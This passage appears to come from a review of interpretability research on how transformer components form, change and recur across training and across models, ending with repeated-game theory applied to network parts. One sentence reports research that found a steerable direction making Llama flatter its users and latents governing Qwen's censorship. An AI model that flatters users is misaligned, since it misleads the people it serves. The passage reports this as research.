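In-context learning emerged early and was dominant for a time. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, it coexisted with the third strategy in the table, a hybrid that combines memorised pairings with the labels in the context, and then the hybrid became dominant. By the end, the model scored 98.7% on the hybrid test, where guessing gives 50%, and always chose the memorised label on the flip test, but it almost never succeeded at pure recall.

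To locate the change, Singh and colleagues combined layers from different checkpoints:

1. They took the second layer and output matrix from the end of training and inserted them into each earlier checkpoint. After the initial period, before the second layer had formed, each combined network behaved almost exactly like the original checkpoint. A second layer from the hybrid period could therefore perform in-context learning when paired with an earlier first layer.
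2. They took the embeddings and first layer from one checkpoint and paired them with the second layers of later checkpoints. The model's behaviour then stayed almost the same, although in the original run it went on changing.

The switch between strategies came from the first layer. During the in-context period, its heads attended from each label to the image just before it, and later to the label itself. The second-layer heads matched the query with the information stored at the label positions and copied the label that fitted best. At first, this information described the preceding image, so the heads followed the pairing in the context. Singh and colleagues believe that the first layer later converted each label into a representation of a typical image from its class, in which case the same matching would select the memorised label. They have not verified this directly.

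Swapping the second-layer heads' final weights into earlier checkpoints had little effect on what the network did, but the heads' attention changed during training. On the flip sequences, they first attended more to the label beside the matching image and later more to the other label. Judging the heads by an attention score alone would be misleading, because by that measure they stopped being induction heads.

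The exchange involved whole layers, so it does not show that each head kept the same function. Two heads in the second layer could have swapped functions without changing the layer's output. The weights may also have changed, but the exchange shows that any changes had little effect on behaviour.

The roles of first-layer heads were flexible too. Ablating heads 1, 4 and 7 in that layer during the in-context period reduced in-context learning to chance. But when the researchers retrained the network from the same initial weights with those three heads switched off throughout, in-context learning emerged only slightly later, so other first-layer heads must have taken over the role.

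### Strategies that cooperate and compete

It is not obvious why in-context learning emerges at all if the hybrid strategy eventually replaces it. Singh and colleagues found that learning the hybrid strategy helps in-context learning emerge. They first trained a network on data with labels randomised in every sequence, so that only in-context learning could succeed, and progress stalled for a long time. When they gave the network the second layer's weights from the end of the standard run, it learned quickly.

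That second layer might have helped because it came from a run where in-context learning had already appeared. The researchers therefore trained another network on data that only the hybrid strategy could solve. Its second layer also enabled in-context learning, but only if they took it after the network had trained on about 10 million to 32 million sequences. Before that the layer was not developed enough, and later it had probably become too specialised.

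The two strategies also compete, because first-layer heads that attend to the labels themselves have less attention left for the preceding images. Once the hybrid strategy had fully formed, in-context learning did not emerge even when the researchers switched to data that allowed both strategies. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition", a term from game theory for rivals that also work together.

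Their mathematical model represents the parts of the circuits by four vectors. The second-layer parts, b and c, belong to both strategies. The first-layer part for in-context learning is a, and the one for the hybrid strategy is d. An asterisk marks the value that a vector needs for its strategy to work perfectly, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of another. The loss is

L = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) × ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

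The bracket is the error of in-context learning plus a constant μ, and the factor after it is the error of the hybrid strategy. Because the two are multiplied, improving either strategy lowers the loss. If μ is positive, perfect in-context learning still leaves some loss, while a perfect hybrid strategy can bring it to zero. The last term, scaled by α, penalises having both a and d and represents the competition in the first layer.

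The simulation gave d 160 entries and the other vectors 20 each, which made d slower to learn. First a, b and c grew together, and in-context learning emerged. As d caught up, the competition term pushed a back to zero, while b and c remained in use. Gradient descent adjusts all four vectors to reduce one shared loss, so the competition in this model is between different ways of lowering the same loss.

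The model also correctly predicted a case in which in-context learning lasts. When μ is zero, in-context learning works as well as the hybrid strategy and is learned faster, so it stays dominant. Singh and colleagues tried to create this condition in a real transformer by making the matching image in the context identical to the query, which makes the match easier. In-context learning then persisted. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer transformer with MLP blocks, although it partly faded in that model's ordinary run.

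### Following one head's complexity

Layer exchanges locate a change when researchers already know which strategies to test for. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for changes without choosing a behaviour in advance. They used the local learning coefficient, which measures how precisely the weights have to be set to keep the loss low. Consider all settings near the current weights whose loss is at most ε higher. Apart from a logarithmic factor, their volume shrinks with ε as

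V(ε) ≈ constant × ε^λ

and λ is the local learning coefficient. Suppose a network has two weights, x and y. If the excess loss is x² + y², the allowed settings form a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If the excess loss is x² alone, y can take any nearby value. The allowed settings then form a strip of width 2√ε, and λ is ½. A lower value means more freedom to change the weights without harm.

Hoogland and colleagues tracked λ in a two-layer attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters and treated plateaus in its curve as boundaries between stages. The model first learned common pairs of tokens and then longer phrases. Previous-token heads formed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth, and training converged in the fifth. Other training runs had similar stages.

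Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, applied the same idea to single heads of this model. They kept the rest of the network fixed and varied only the head's weights v around their current values v\*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ (average of ℓ(v) − ℓ(v\*))

where ℓ is the loss on n samples and the average covers nearby settings that a random search visits. The number β controls how strongly the search favours settings with low loss. The samples can come from the training data or from one type of text, such as code.

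The λ curves of the model's 16 heads started out similar and then diverged. When the heads were grouped automatically by the shape of their curves, the groups matched a separate classification based on what the heads do at the end of training. Induction heads ended with relatively low λ, while second-layer heads that had memorised many phrases ended with higher λ, which fits the idea that λ measures complexity.

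The two induction heads, 1.6 and 1.7, ended with almost the same value on the training data. On code, head 1.6 had a clearly higher value, and ablating it mostly harmed predictions of repeated syntax and punctuation. It also formed several thousand steps after head 1.7. An apparent single phase change in the loss can therefore include separate changes in individual heads.

Some heads changed function during training. At step 8,500, heads that later became previous-token or induction heads still helped predict simple phrases. Head 0.7 was important for one set of phrases at that point, but by the end of training, at step 50,000, ablating it mostly harmed the prediction of closing brackets. Path patching indicated that first-layer phrase heads had begun to pass information to head 1.5, which depended on it to match nested brackets.

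The coefficient alone cannot establish these changes of role, because different roles can be equally complex. The evidence for them comes from the researchers' ablations and path patching. The estimate also assumes that the weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training, so Wang, Hoogland and colleagues trust the order of the values more than their size.

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) measured how small changes to each head's weights in the same model affect predictions of particular tokens. Repeated sequences became distinct from other text in these measurements during the third and fourth stages, when the induction circuit formed. The overall pattern was similar across four seeds.

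### Created, reassigned or ended

A phase change can create a role that no head had before, as the induction-head transition does. The heads, identified by their addresses, stay the same because the architecture fixes those addresses before training. Heads that take on the new role may already be doing something else. In the 3-million-parameter model, they switched to it from predicting simple phrases.

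The later switch from in-context learning to the hybrid strategy was a different kind of reassignment. The first-layer heads changed their operation, while the second-layer heads kept theirs but affected the answer differently because their inputs were new. The second-layer heads therefore persisted if we identify a head by how it transforms its input, but not if we identify it by its contribution to the model's strategy. In Pythia-160M, by contrast, the name-mover role persisted while the heads performing it changed.

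Reassignment can also be gradual. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a one-layer model with two heads to sort lists of numbers. At first, both heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. With ordinary lists, both heads kept copying but later divided the numbers between them. When the numbers in the training lists were closer together, one head's range slowly shrank, and it then switched to suppressing numbers instead of copying them.

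### From two layers to large models

The induction-head results have the best support beyond small models. Olsson and colleagues found the transition in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and the timing formula holds up to 7 billion. The feature directions that turn near step 1,000 in Pythia do so in the same early part of training as the induction-head transition, but the timing alone does not show that the two changes are connected.

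The shift to the hybrid strategy is less general. In Singh and colleagues' two-layer attention-only models, in-context learning emerged with only one of the three token position encodings they tried. With 1,600 image classes and five images per class, it never appeared. In a version with MLP blocks, 12,800 classes and five images per class, it disappeared and then returned. In Olsson and colleagues' language models, the in-context learning score did not decline comparably, although a steady score could hide a change of mechanism.

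In a two-layer network, a second-layer head can receive processed information only from the first layer, so a change there can alter what every second-layer head does. In a deeper model, information can take many more routes, and another head may take over a role. When Dahiya and Blondin copied a single head's final weights into an early checkpoint of Pythia-160M, the model still lacked most of its later improvement on indirect object identification (IOI), so that improvement depended on changes elsewhere in the network.

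## Comparisons between separately trained models of different sizes

Because addresses cannot identify the same component in separately trained models, any claim that two such models share a component must be based on its firing pattern, its geometry after some kind of alignment, or its causal role.

These criteria are relevant to both the weak version of the universality hypothesis (the same algorithm) and the strong version (the same internal representation as well). Strong universality can reasonably require that a simple map, such as a rotation, turns one model's representation into the other's. It cannot require features to have identical directions, because each network's coordinates are arbitrary. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) adds a stricter standard, implementation universality, which a neuron or head meets only if other models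 have a neuron or head that specialises in the same function.

### Neurons that recur across seeds

Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that meet this standard in a setting where they should be easier to find. They compared five copies of GPT-2 small that differed only in their random seeds and, separately, five such copies of GPT-2 medium. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activations correlated most closely with its own over 100 million tokens.

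The best of tens of thousands of correlations will often be fairly high even if no neuron has a true counterpart. They therefore repeated the search with a random-rotation baseline, multiplying each layer's activations by a random matrix. This replaces the neurons with an equal number of random mixtures, which carry essentially the same information but do not line up with single neurons. The score for a neuron is

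excess correlation = average of (best match among neurons − best match among mixtures)

over the other four models. If a neuron's best matches average 0.80 among neurons and 0.25 among mixtures, its excess correlation is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if the excess was above 0.5, though they acknowledge that no threshold is principled.

By this standard, 4.16% of the neurons in GPT-2 small were universal, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 1.27% (1,253 of 98,304) in GPT-2 medium. Universal neurons usually had a clear function. Some fired on a particular letter, others after a comma or in medical text, and one made the model less likely to predict a number that could be a year.

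The low percentages show that the models mostly divide information among their neurons in different ways. The models could still represent the same information, because two layers can spread it over many neurons differently, and the baseline is deliberately designed not to count that as a match.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied the same measure to five GPT-2 small models at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% to 5.7%. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 roughly doubled the share, and raising it to 0.6 cut it by more than half. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one, with rates above 90% in the last two layers and lower rates in the middle of the network. Chance cannot explain this, because only about one neuron in 20 was universal. But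 Nandan and colleagues did not test whether these neurons kept the same function, and their first checkpoint came a quarter of the way through training.

They also report that zeroing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others, about 95% of the neurons in the MLP blocks, changed them very little. If the result is right, most of each block is nearly superfluous, which is surprising enough to need replication.

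### Attention heads across seeds

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared attention heads in a similar way. They trained 26 kinds of GPT-style model with 7 to 124 million parameters, using 50 seeds for most kinds and five for the largest. They recorded how each head distributed its attention on 100 prompts. They defined a head's stability as the cosine similarity between its attention pattern and that of the most similar head in the same layer of another model, averaged over the other models.

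In one eight-layer model, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were the least stable in most of the deeper models too. But heads in early and late layers also resembled the other heads in their own layer, which makes it easier to find a close match in another model. Part of the lower stability in middle layers may therefore reflect greater variety among their heads. The measure also leaves out what a head writes, so two heads could have the same attention pattern but copy different information.

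Switching from Adam to AdamW, which handles weight decay differently, made heads in the deeper models clearly more stable and hardly affected prediction quality. How much heads recur therefore depends partly on training settings. The residual stream seemed more stable than the heads, but Bali and colleagues measured it with a different similarity index, which ignores rotations, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

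Gurnee and colleagues found that counterpart neurons tend to lie at similar depths, and Bali and colleagues found the same for heads. When Bali and colleagues mapped heads from models with different numbers of layers, the heads grouped by relative depth. To find the counterpart of a neuron or head from the middle of one model, it is therefore better to look in the middle of a different-sized model than in its layer with the same number.

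### Are the seeds rotated copies of one another?

If each seed learns the same representation in its own coordinates, one rotation should map one model's activations onto another's. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on nine Pythia-70M models with different seeds. Let X and Y be two models' activations on the same text, with one row per token. McCann computed the orthogonal matrix R that minimises

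‖XR − Y‖

and checked whether an SAE trained on one model would work on another's activations after this rotation. Without it, the SAE's reconstructions in the middle and later layers were worse than simply predicting the average activation. With it, the SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

The rotations looked random. In d dimensions, the distance ‖R − I‖ between a random rotation R and the identity I is about √(2d), which is 32.0 for the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M. The measured distances averaged 31.99. If changing the seed had only reordered the axes, R would have been close to a permutation matrix, but the best permutation was only about 7% closer to R than the identity was.

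Good reconstruction is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems. McCann also trained small transformers to check whether brackets match. An SAE trained on the activations of one of these models explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as those activations. An SAE can therefore reconstruct inputs well even if they contain none of the features it learned.

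A more direct test is whether a latent fires on the same tokens in both models. In the Pythia models, the average correlation between a latent's activations in the two models was below 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. Rotation therefore recovers a good deal of shared structure, but the models are far from exact rotated copies. McCann used a single SAE for both models, so differences between SAE seeds cannot explain why the correlations are not higher.

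One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the others. McCann trained a separate SAE on each Pythia model and compared their decoder directions without applying a rotation. Nearly all latents in the intermediate layers had a close counterpart in the other SAE, with an average cosine above 0.9. If a random rotation separated the models, the best match among several thousand latents would typically have a cosine below 0.2. McCann's explanation is that the decoders align while the encoders read from a rotated frame. But an SAE's encoder and decoder work in the same residual stream, so a rotation should affect both. The two SAEs may have started from the same random directions and kept many of them, though McCann does not test this.

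The same method shows that directions also turn within one training run. An SAE from step 3,000 of one Pythia model failed on layer 3 of the final checkpoint until McCann rotated the activations. It then explained 73% of the variance. The rotation was about half as far from the identity matrix as the rotations between seeds. This agrees with Ge and colleagues, who found turning directions using crosscoders, but McCann's result covers only one pair of checkpoints.

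The best test of causal roles comes from the bracket-matching transformers. Five networks trained from different seeds behaved almost identically, and four of them used the first one's input and output weights. McCann aligned these four with the first and used the effects of ablating the first network's components to predict the effects of ablating their counterparts. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was only 0.52 to 0.69, so matching components could differ in importance even when the networks behaved similarly and shared some weights.

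### One dictionary for several model families

Unlike a rotation, a shared dictionary can connect models of different widths, because each model has its own encoder and decoder for a common set of latents, as each checkpoint does in a crosscoder. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained such a dictionary on models of about 1 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. The models tokenize text differently, so *SharedSAE* cut the text into the shortest stretches that began and ended at a token boundary in all four, and compared activations at the end of each stretch.

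The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for a separate SAE on each model. When the 128 active latents for a piece of text were selected separately for each model, an average of 59 were common to all four. The median correlation between a latent's activations in different models was 0.785, which was 1.8 times the figure for SAEs trained separately and matched afterwards.

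Some of this agreement comes from the training, which made the models use a common set of latents and rewarded each latent for helping to reconstruct the other models' activations. As a fairer test, Ognev and colleagues trained the dictionary on three of the models, froze it, and fitted only a new encoder and decoder for the fourth. The fourth model's reconstruction was about 98% as good as with its own SAE. The same dictionary can therefore describe a model that had no part in creating it, but that model may not compute with those latents as units, since the new encoder only needs to find the relevant information somewhere in the activations.

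The latents' meanings carried over between models better than their effects did. When a description clearly fitted a latent in at least one model, it usually fitted in the others too, but only 17% of latents had such a description. Scores for how closely a latent tracks its input had an average correlation between models of only 0.52, and scores for how strongly it influences the output had one of only 0.48. Ognev and colleagues conclude that the models share latents but partly differ in how they use them.

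*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a similar dictionary for Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3 models. The dictionary also worked on OLMo without further SAE training. Across 590 candidate features, the sets of inputs that most strongly activated the same feature in two models had a median Jaccard overlap of 0.57.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) looked for features that models do not share. They reserved part of a crosscoder's dictionary for each model and left the rest for both. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

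The part reserved for Qwen contained a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening or weakening it changed how much Qwen censored its answers on sensitive topics. Llama had a latent for American exceptionalism, and GPT-OSS had one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Jiralerspong and Bricken also used the shared part to translate a direction that makes Llama flatter the user into one for Qwen, where it had much the same effect.

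These results are evidence against a complete version of strong universality, but they do not measure how far the models fall short of it. In the main comparison, the researchers set the size of the reserved part at 5% in advance. On artificial data, their method found more of the truly exclusive features than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it also labelled more shared features as exclusive.

### How to extract an algorithmic core

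An alternative to matching units one by one is to find the part of the activations that a task needs and compare what happens inside it. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, calls this part an algorithmic core. It is a small subspace that is both necessary and sufficient for the task. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on N inputs, record the activations at one layer, subtract their mean, and store them as the rows of a matrix H.
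2. For each input, compute how sensitive the task's output is to a small change in each coordinate of the activation. Store these gradients as the rows of a matrix J.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition HJᵀ = UΣVᵀ. An entry of HJᵀ is large when an activation lies along a direction that affects the output. The leading columns of U therefore pick out directions that vary across inputs and also matter to the task.
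4. Keep the first r columns of U, written Uᵣ, and convert them back into directions in the model. The core is the span of HᵀUᵣ.

Schiffman calls the core sufficient if the model still performs the task when Ph replaces the activation h, where P is the projection onto the core. The core is necessary if performance falls to about chance when h − Ph replaces h.

### Cores in small transformers

Schiffman first trained three one-layer transformers with different seeds to predict a sequence that moves among four states. At each step, the sequence stays in its current state with probability 0.75 and moves to the next one with probability 0.25. The models had 64-dimensional activations, but keeping only a three-dimensional core gave 74.8% accuracy, the same as the full model. Removing the core reduced accuracy to about 25%, which is chance.

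The three cores were nearly orthogonal, with angles of 76 to 89 degrees between them. Schiffman used canonical correlation analysis to compare their contents regardless of direction. This method finds the combination of coordinates in each subspace that gives the highest correlation between the two, then the next highest, and so on. The first two correlations were 0.999 for every pair of models and the third was between 0.93 and 0.96, so the average was about 0.98.

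In a later comparison with 12 seeds, random three-dimensional subspaces of the trained models reached 0.89 and 0.65 on the first two correlations, so high values there are weak evidence of a shared core. The third correlation is more informative, because the cores reached 0.95 on it, while random subspaces reached 0.16 and cores extracted from untrained models reached 0.45.

Schiffman also fitted a linear map from the core's state at one step to its state at the next. The map's eigenvalues were almost the same as those that govern the sequence. This match is limited evidence about the models, because the task leaves them little room to differ. Predicting the sequence's next state requires only the current one, and the four states span three dimensions once their mean is removed. Any subspace that records the current state would give nearly the same eigenvalues, because the map would describe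 how the states follow one another.

Addition modulo 53, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 52, allows more solutions. A network can represent each number as an angle and add the angles, using any of 26 frequencies. Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers on the task. They memorised the training examples first and worked on new ones only around epoch 800, a delay known as grokking. The extracted cores became necessary and sufficient at the same time.

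Schiffman fitted the operation "add 1" inside each core and found rotations in all three models. But the models differed in which frequencies they used and how many. They had learned the same method and encoded it differently, as weak universality predicts.

When training continued to epoch 20,000, the cores grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions, although the models could already do the task. The number of dimensions sufficient for good performance stayed stable, but Schiffman had to remove far more of them to destroy performance. The cause was weight decay, which shrinks the weights and so favours solutions whose weights have a small sum of squares. Suppose a correct answer needs a total signal of 1. If one frequency supplies all of it, the sum of squares is 1. If 26 frequencies supply equal parts, the sum is 26 × (1/26)², or 1/26. Weight decay therefore spreads the computation over every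 available frequency. When Schiffman turned it off after grokking, the cores stayed compact.

More usable frequencies also made the models generalise sooner. In further runs, the delay before grokking shortened as the modulus grew, in line with a formula that Schiffman derived from the same argument.

This growth makes it harder to track a mechanism through training. Removing the core found at epoch 800 would break the model at that epoch but might not break it later, because other frequencies would perform the same computation. A researcher testing whether the core is necessary could then wrongly conclude that the original mechanism had disappeared, when the model had only added copies of it.

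### Cores in models from 124 million to 32 billion parameters

Schiffman also extracted cores from GPT-2 small, medium and large, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. For subject–verb agreement, a single axis was enough in every model. The table gives the probability that a model favours a plural verb more strongly after a plural subject than after a singular one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and one near 0 means the preference is reversed.

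| Change to the model | Range across the six models |
|---|---|
| None | 0.81–0.93 |
| Keep only the axis | 0.92–1.00 |
| Remove the axis | 0.10–0.24 |
| Flip the position along the axis | 0.02–0.09 |

Removing the axis made performance worse than chance, probably because most prompts contain a second noun of the opposite number, as in "The key to the cabinets". Without the axis, the model may make the verb agree with that noun. Flipping the axis during text generation also produced agreement errors in verbs that Schiffman had not used to find the axis.

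Schiffman correlated the models' positions along the axis on the same prompts. The correlations were 0.92 to 0.97 within the GPT-2 family and 0.62 to 0.94 for pairs that included at least one of the other models. Any axes that separate singular from plural would correlate to some extent, but the correlations remained positive after Schiffman removed the effect of the two nouns' grammatical number.

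The agreement axis supports a limited form of strong universality, because a position along it means much the same in all six models. But the axis is in the last eighth of the layers, where the verb is largely determined, so the models could represent the result similarly and still compute it differently.

Indirect object identification (IOI) is more informative because it takes several steps. A core at the last token could reverse the model's answer, but the model could still do the task without it. Schiffman therefore extracted two cores, one at the second mention of the repeated name and one at the last token. Together they had 16 to 143 dimensions, depending on the model. On new sentences with new names, keeping only these cores preserved almost perfect performance, and flipping either one reversed the answer. Removing both lowered the score to between 0.53 and 0.69, close to chance.

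A matrix A links the two cores:

z₂ ≈ m₂ + A(z₁ − m₁)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the states of the earlier and later core, and m₁ and m₂ are their averages. When Schiffman changed the earlier core's state, a model's own matrix predicted on average 77% of the resulting change in the later core. A matrix from another model predicted 60% after Schiffman aligned the two models' coordinates using their ordinary activations. With a shuffled alignment, it predicted none of the change.

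The IOI cores are the best evidence here for weak universality because they rest on interventions in models that differ in size, architecture and training data. However, they describe the algorithm only coarsely, showing that information about the repeated name passes from its second mention to the last token in a similar way across these models, but not which intermediate steps carry it.

Sun and Toneva compared the GPT-2 and Pythia families on IOI and found that models can differ at a finer level. Gurnee and colleagues also cite research on toy models in which more than one algorithm could perform the same task. Whether weak universality holds therefore depends on how much detail an algorithm has to include.

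### Attention design and model size

Tigges and colleagues found that larger Pythia models tend to have larger circuits. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that the design of the attention layers matters more than the number of parameters. Each head has its own matrices in multi-head attention, but in grouped-query attention several heads share the matrices for the keys (used to choose positions) and the values (the content a head copies).

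Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. For each task, Venkatesh ablated heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until performance fell by 80%. The table shows how many ablations this took.

| Model | IOI | Repeated sequences | Recall of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
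| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The difference between the families is clear, but these six models cannot show that attention design causes it. Every Pythia model has one design and every Qwen model has the other, and Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and that only matched models trained with each design could isolate its effect. The fact-recall prompts also differed, with sentences to complete for Pythia and questions to answer for Qwen.

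The ablations also differ. In the Qwen models, six or seven heads share each set of keys and values, and removing a shared set disrupts all of them. Six ablations in Qwen2.5-7B could therefore affect up to 42 heads, more than the 28 that Venkatesh removed from Pythia-6.9B for the same task. By that count, the Qwen circuit for repeated sequences may be no more concentrated than the Pythia one.

In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both IOI and factual recall was in the first layer. Later layers may depend on its output for almost any text. The control ablations removed heads from other layers, so they do not show that this head is specifically important to these tasks.

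Within each family, the effect of size depends on the task. The repeated-sequence task took more ablations in the larger models of both families, while IOI and factual recall show no steady trend. Venkatesh also reports an abrupt change in how Qwen recalls facts between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. That claim rests on three models, and for the smallest, the paper reports eight ablations in the text but one in the results table.

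The largest model in any of these comparisons is Qwen2.5 32B, and the largest in the feature comparisons is GPT-OSS-20B. Venkatesh mentions an earlier analysis of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, in which standard circuit methods still worked but the researchers only partly understood the components they found. That analysis does not show whether a separately trained model would contain the same components.

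## Whether these components can be players in a repeated game

Theories in which parts of a network bargain need those parts to last, but persistence alone does not make something a player. In game theory, a player has its own payoff and chooses between actions. Repetition can make cooperation possible because, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Game Theory* explains, players can base their actions on how their opponents played in earlier rounds. To be a player in a repeated game, a part of a network would therefore have to still exist in later rounds, have its own payoff, have access to some record of past play, and be able to act differently depending on that record.

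### When cooperation pays

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Discounted Repeated Games*, use these payoffs, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

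In a single round, defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so both defect and get 1 instead of 3. If the game has no fixed end, they can do better with a strategy called grim trigger, which is to cooperate until anyone defects and then to defect forever. Let δ be the discount factor, the value a player places now on one unit of payoff in the next round. With both players using grim trigger, continued cooperation is worth

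3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

A player who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperation is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which gives

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

Milder punishments require more patience. Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move, so a player can defect once and then go back to cooperating. The player gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round, so only a δ of at least 2/3 deters this.

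Players may also vanish. If the game continues to the next round with probability p, Luna, in *Repeated Games*, discounts future payoffs by both δ and p. The grim-trigger condition becomes

δp ≥ 0.5

A player with a 50% chance of reaching the next round would have to value the future as highly as the present.

Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham's *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games* states that if some outcome is better for everyone than an equilibrium of the single round, sufficiently patient players can sustain that outcome. But defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, so players may fail to cooperate however patient they are.

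### Survival depends on the length of a round

SAE latents are a convenient example because researchers have estimated how many survive training. In Pythia-160M, Stecher and colleagues found that 43% of the broadest-firing latents survived, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest-firing ones. They did not apply repeated-game theory to these figures, so the calculation here is an extrapolation from their data.

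If the risk of vanishing is the same in each of the five intervals between checkpoints, these figures imply survival rates of about 0.84 per interval for broad latents and 0.36 for narrow ones. Only the broad latents pass the 0.5 threshold if each interval is one round and the players do not discount the future.

However, the researchers chose the checkpoints, and the intervals range from 9,000 to 40,000 training steps. If the risk is constant per step instead, the result depends on how many steps make up a round:

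| Length of a round | Survival, broad latents | Survival, narrow latents |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 steps | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| 28,400 steps (the average interval) | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| 9,000 steps | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Narrow latents pass if a round is shorter than about 19,000 steps, and broad latents pass if it is shorter than about 117,000. If the other player can also vanish, and does so independently, the chance that both survive is the product of their separate survival probabilities. A broad and a narrow latent would both survive an average interval 30% of the time, and 1,000 steps 96% of the time.

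A round naturally lasts as long as one player needs to respond to another. Gradient descent changes the weights at every step, so a round could be as short as a single step. Nearly every latent would survive a round that short, which would make survival the easiest of the four conditions to meet.

The constant risk is a simplification. Stecher and colleagues weighted each lost latent by the number of tokens on which it had fired. By this count, deaths per step were about three times as frequent between steps 1,000 and 10,000 as afterwards in Pythia-160M, and about 12 times as frequent in Pythia-410M. Part of the difference may be due to the longer intervals between later checkpoints, which miss latents that formed and vanished within them. Still, a latent that survives the early period probably has a better chance of lasting than the table suggests.

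Some features may also seem to die only because a new SAE fails to find them. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of latents were stable across seeds when 64 could be active on each token, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. If a new SAE finds only 64% of the narrow features that are still present, a match rate of 0.36 would mean a true survival rate of 0.36/0.64, or 0.56. The narrow latents would then pass even if a round lasted the average interval.

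Researchers may be able to estimate this noise without training many SAEs. *Neighbor Crowding* used six statistics of a single SAE to rank a stable latent above an unstable one about 87% of the time, compared with 61% using firing frequency alone.

### A lasting address or subspace

An attention head identified by its layer and head number survives training with probability 1 because the architecture does not change. Head 4.6 of Pythia-160M, for example, still existed after it stopped copying names. That change in behaviour does not make it a different player, since players can change strategy. But a player in a repeated game also needs a lasting interest in the outcome, and a fixed location in the network does not give the head one.

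Subspaces have a different problem, because even one that lasts does not determine how many players there are or what each player's preferences are. The subspace containing an SAE's unstable latents is more reproducible than the latents themselves, but rotating the axes within it, as in the example of the animals' size and danger, would give different players from the same activations.

### When new players replace old ones

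A role in a network can outlast the attention heads that fill it, and economists have studied cooperation in games where new players replace old ones. *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (Kandori, 1992) models an organisation run by a succession of agents who each serve for a limited time. It shows that the agents can approximately sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if their terms, and the overlaps between them, are long enough.

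A player in its last round can't be punished later for defecting. A simple example, not Kandori's own construction, shows one way around this problem. Suppose that each player plays for 2n rounds, the first n with an older partner and the next n with a younger one, and does not discount the future. Both partners cooperate until the older player's last round, when the older player defects and the younger one still cooperates. After any other defection, everyone defects forever, including players who join later.

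The last round now works like a pension. An older player who defects one round early gains 2 but then gets 1 instead of 5 in the last round, a loss of 4. The younger player accepts a payoff of 0 in that round, because defecting would gain 1 and cost all the cooperation still to come. Each player's average payoff per round is

3 − 1/(2n)

which is 2.5 when n is 1 and 2.95 when n is 10. The longer the players live, the closer they come to the full cooperative payoff of 3. But newcomers have to know what happened before they joined, or they could not carry on the punishment.

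The players can leave on different schedules. *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games* (2023) gives an example with three players in which one is replaced in odd-numbered periods and the other two are replaced together in even-numbered periods.

*Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) studies games in which some players play repeatedly and others play only once. The one-time players always choose the action with the highest payoff in the current round. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma they therefore defect every time, and so does the long-run player.

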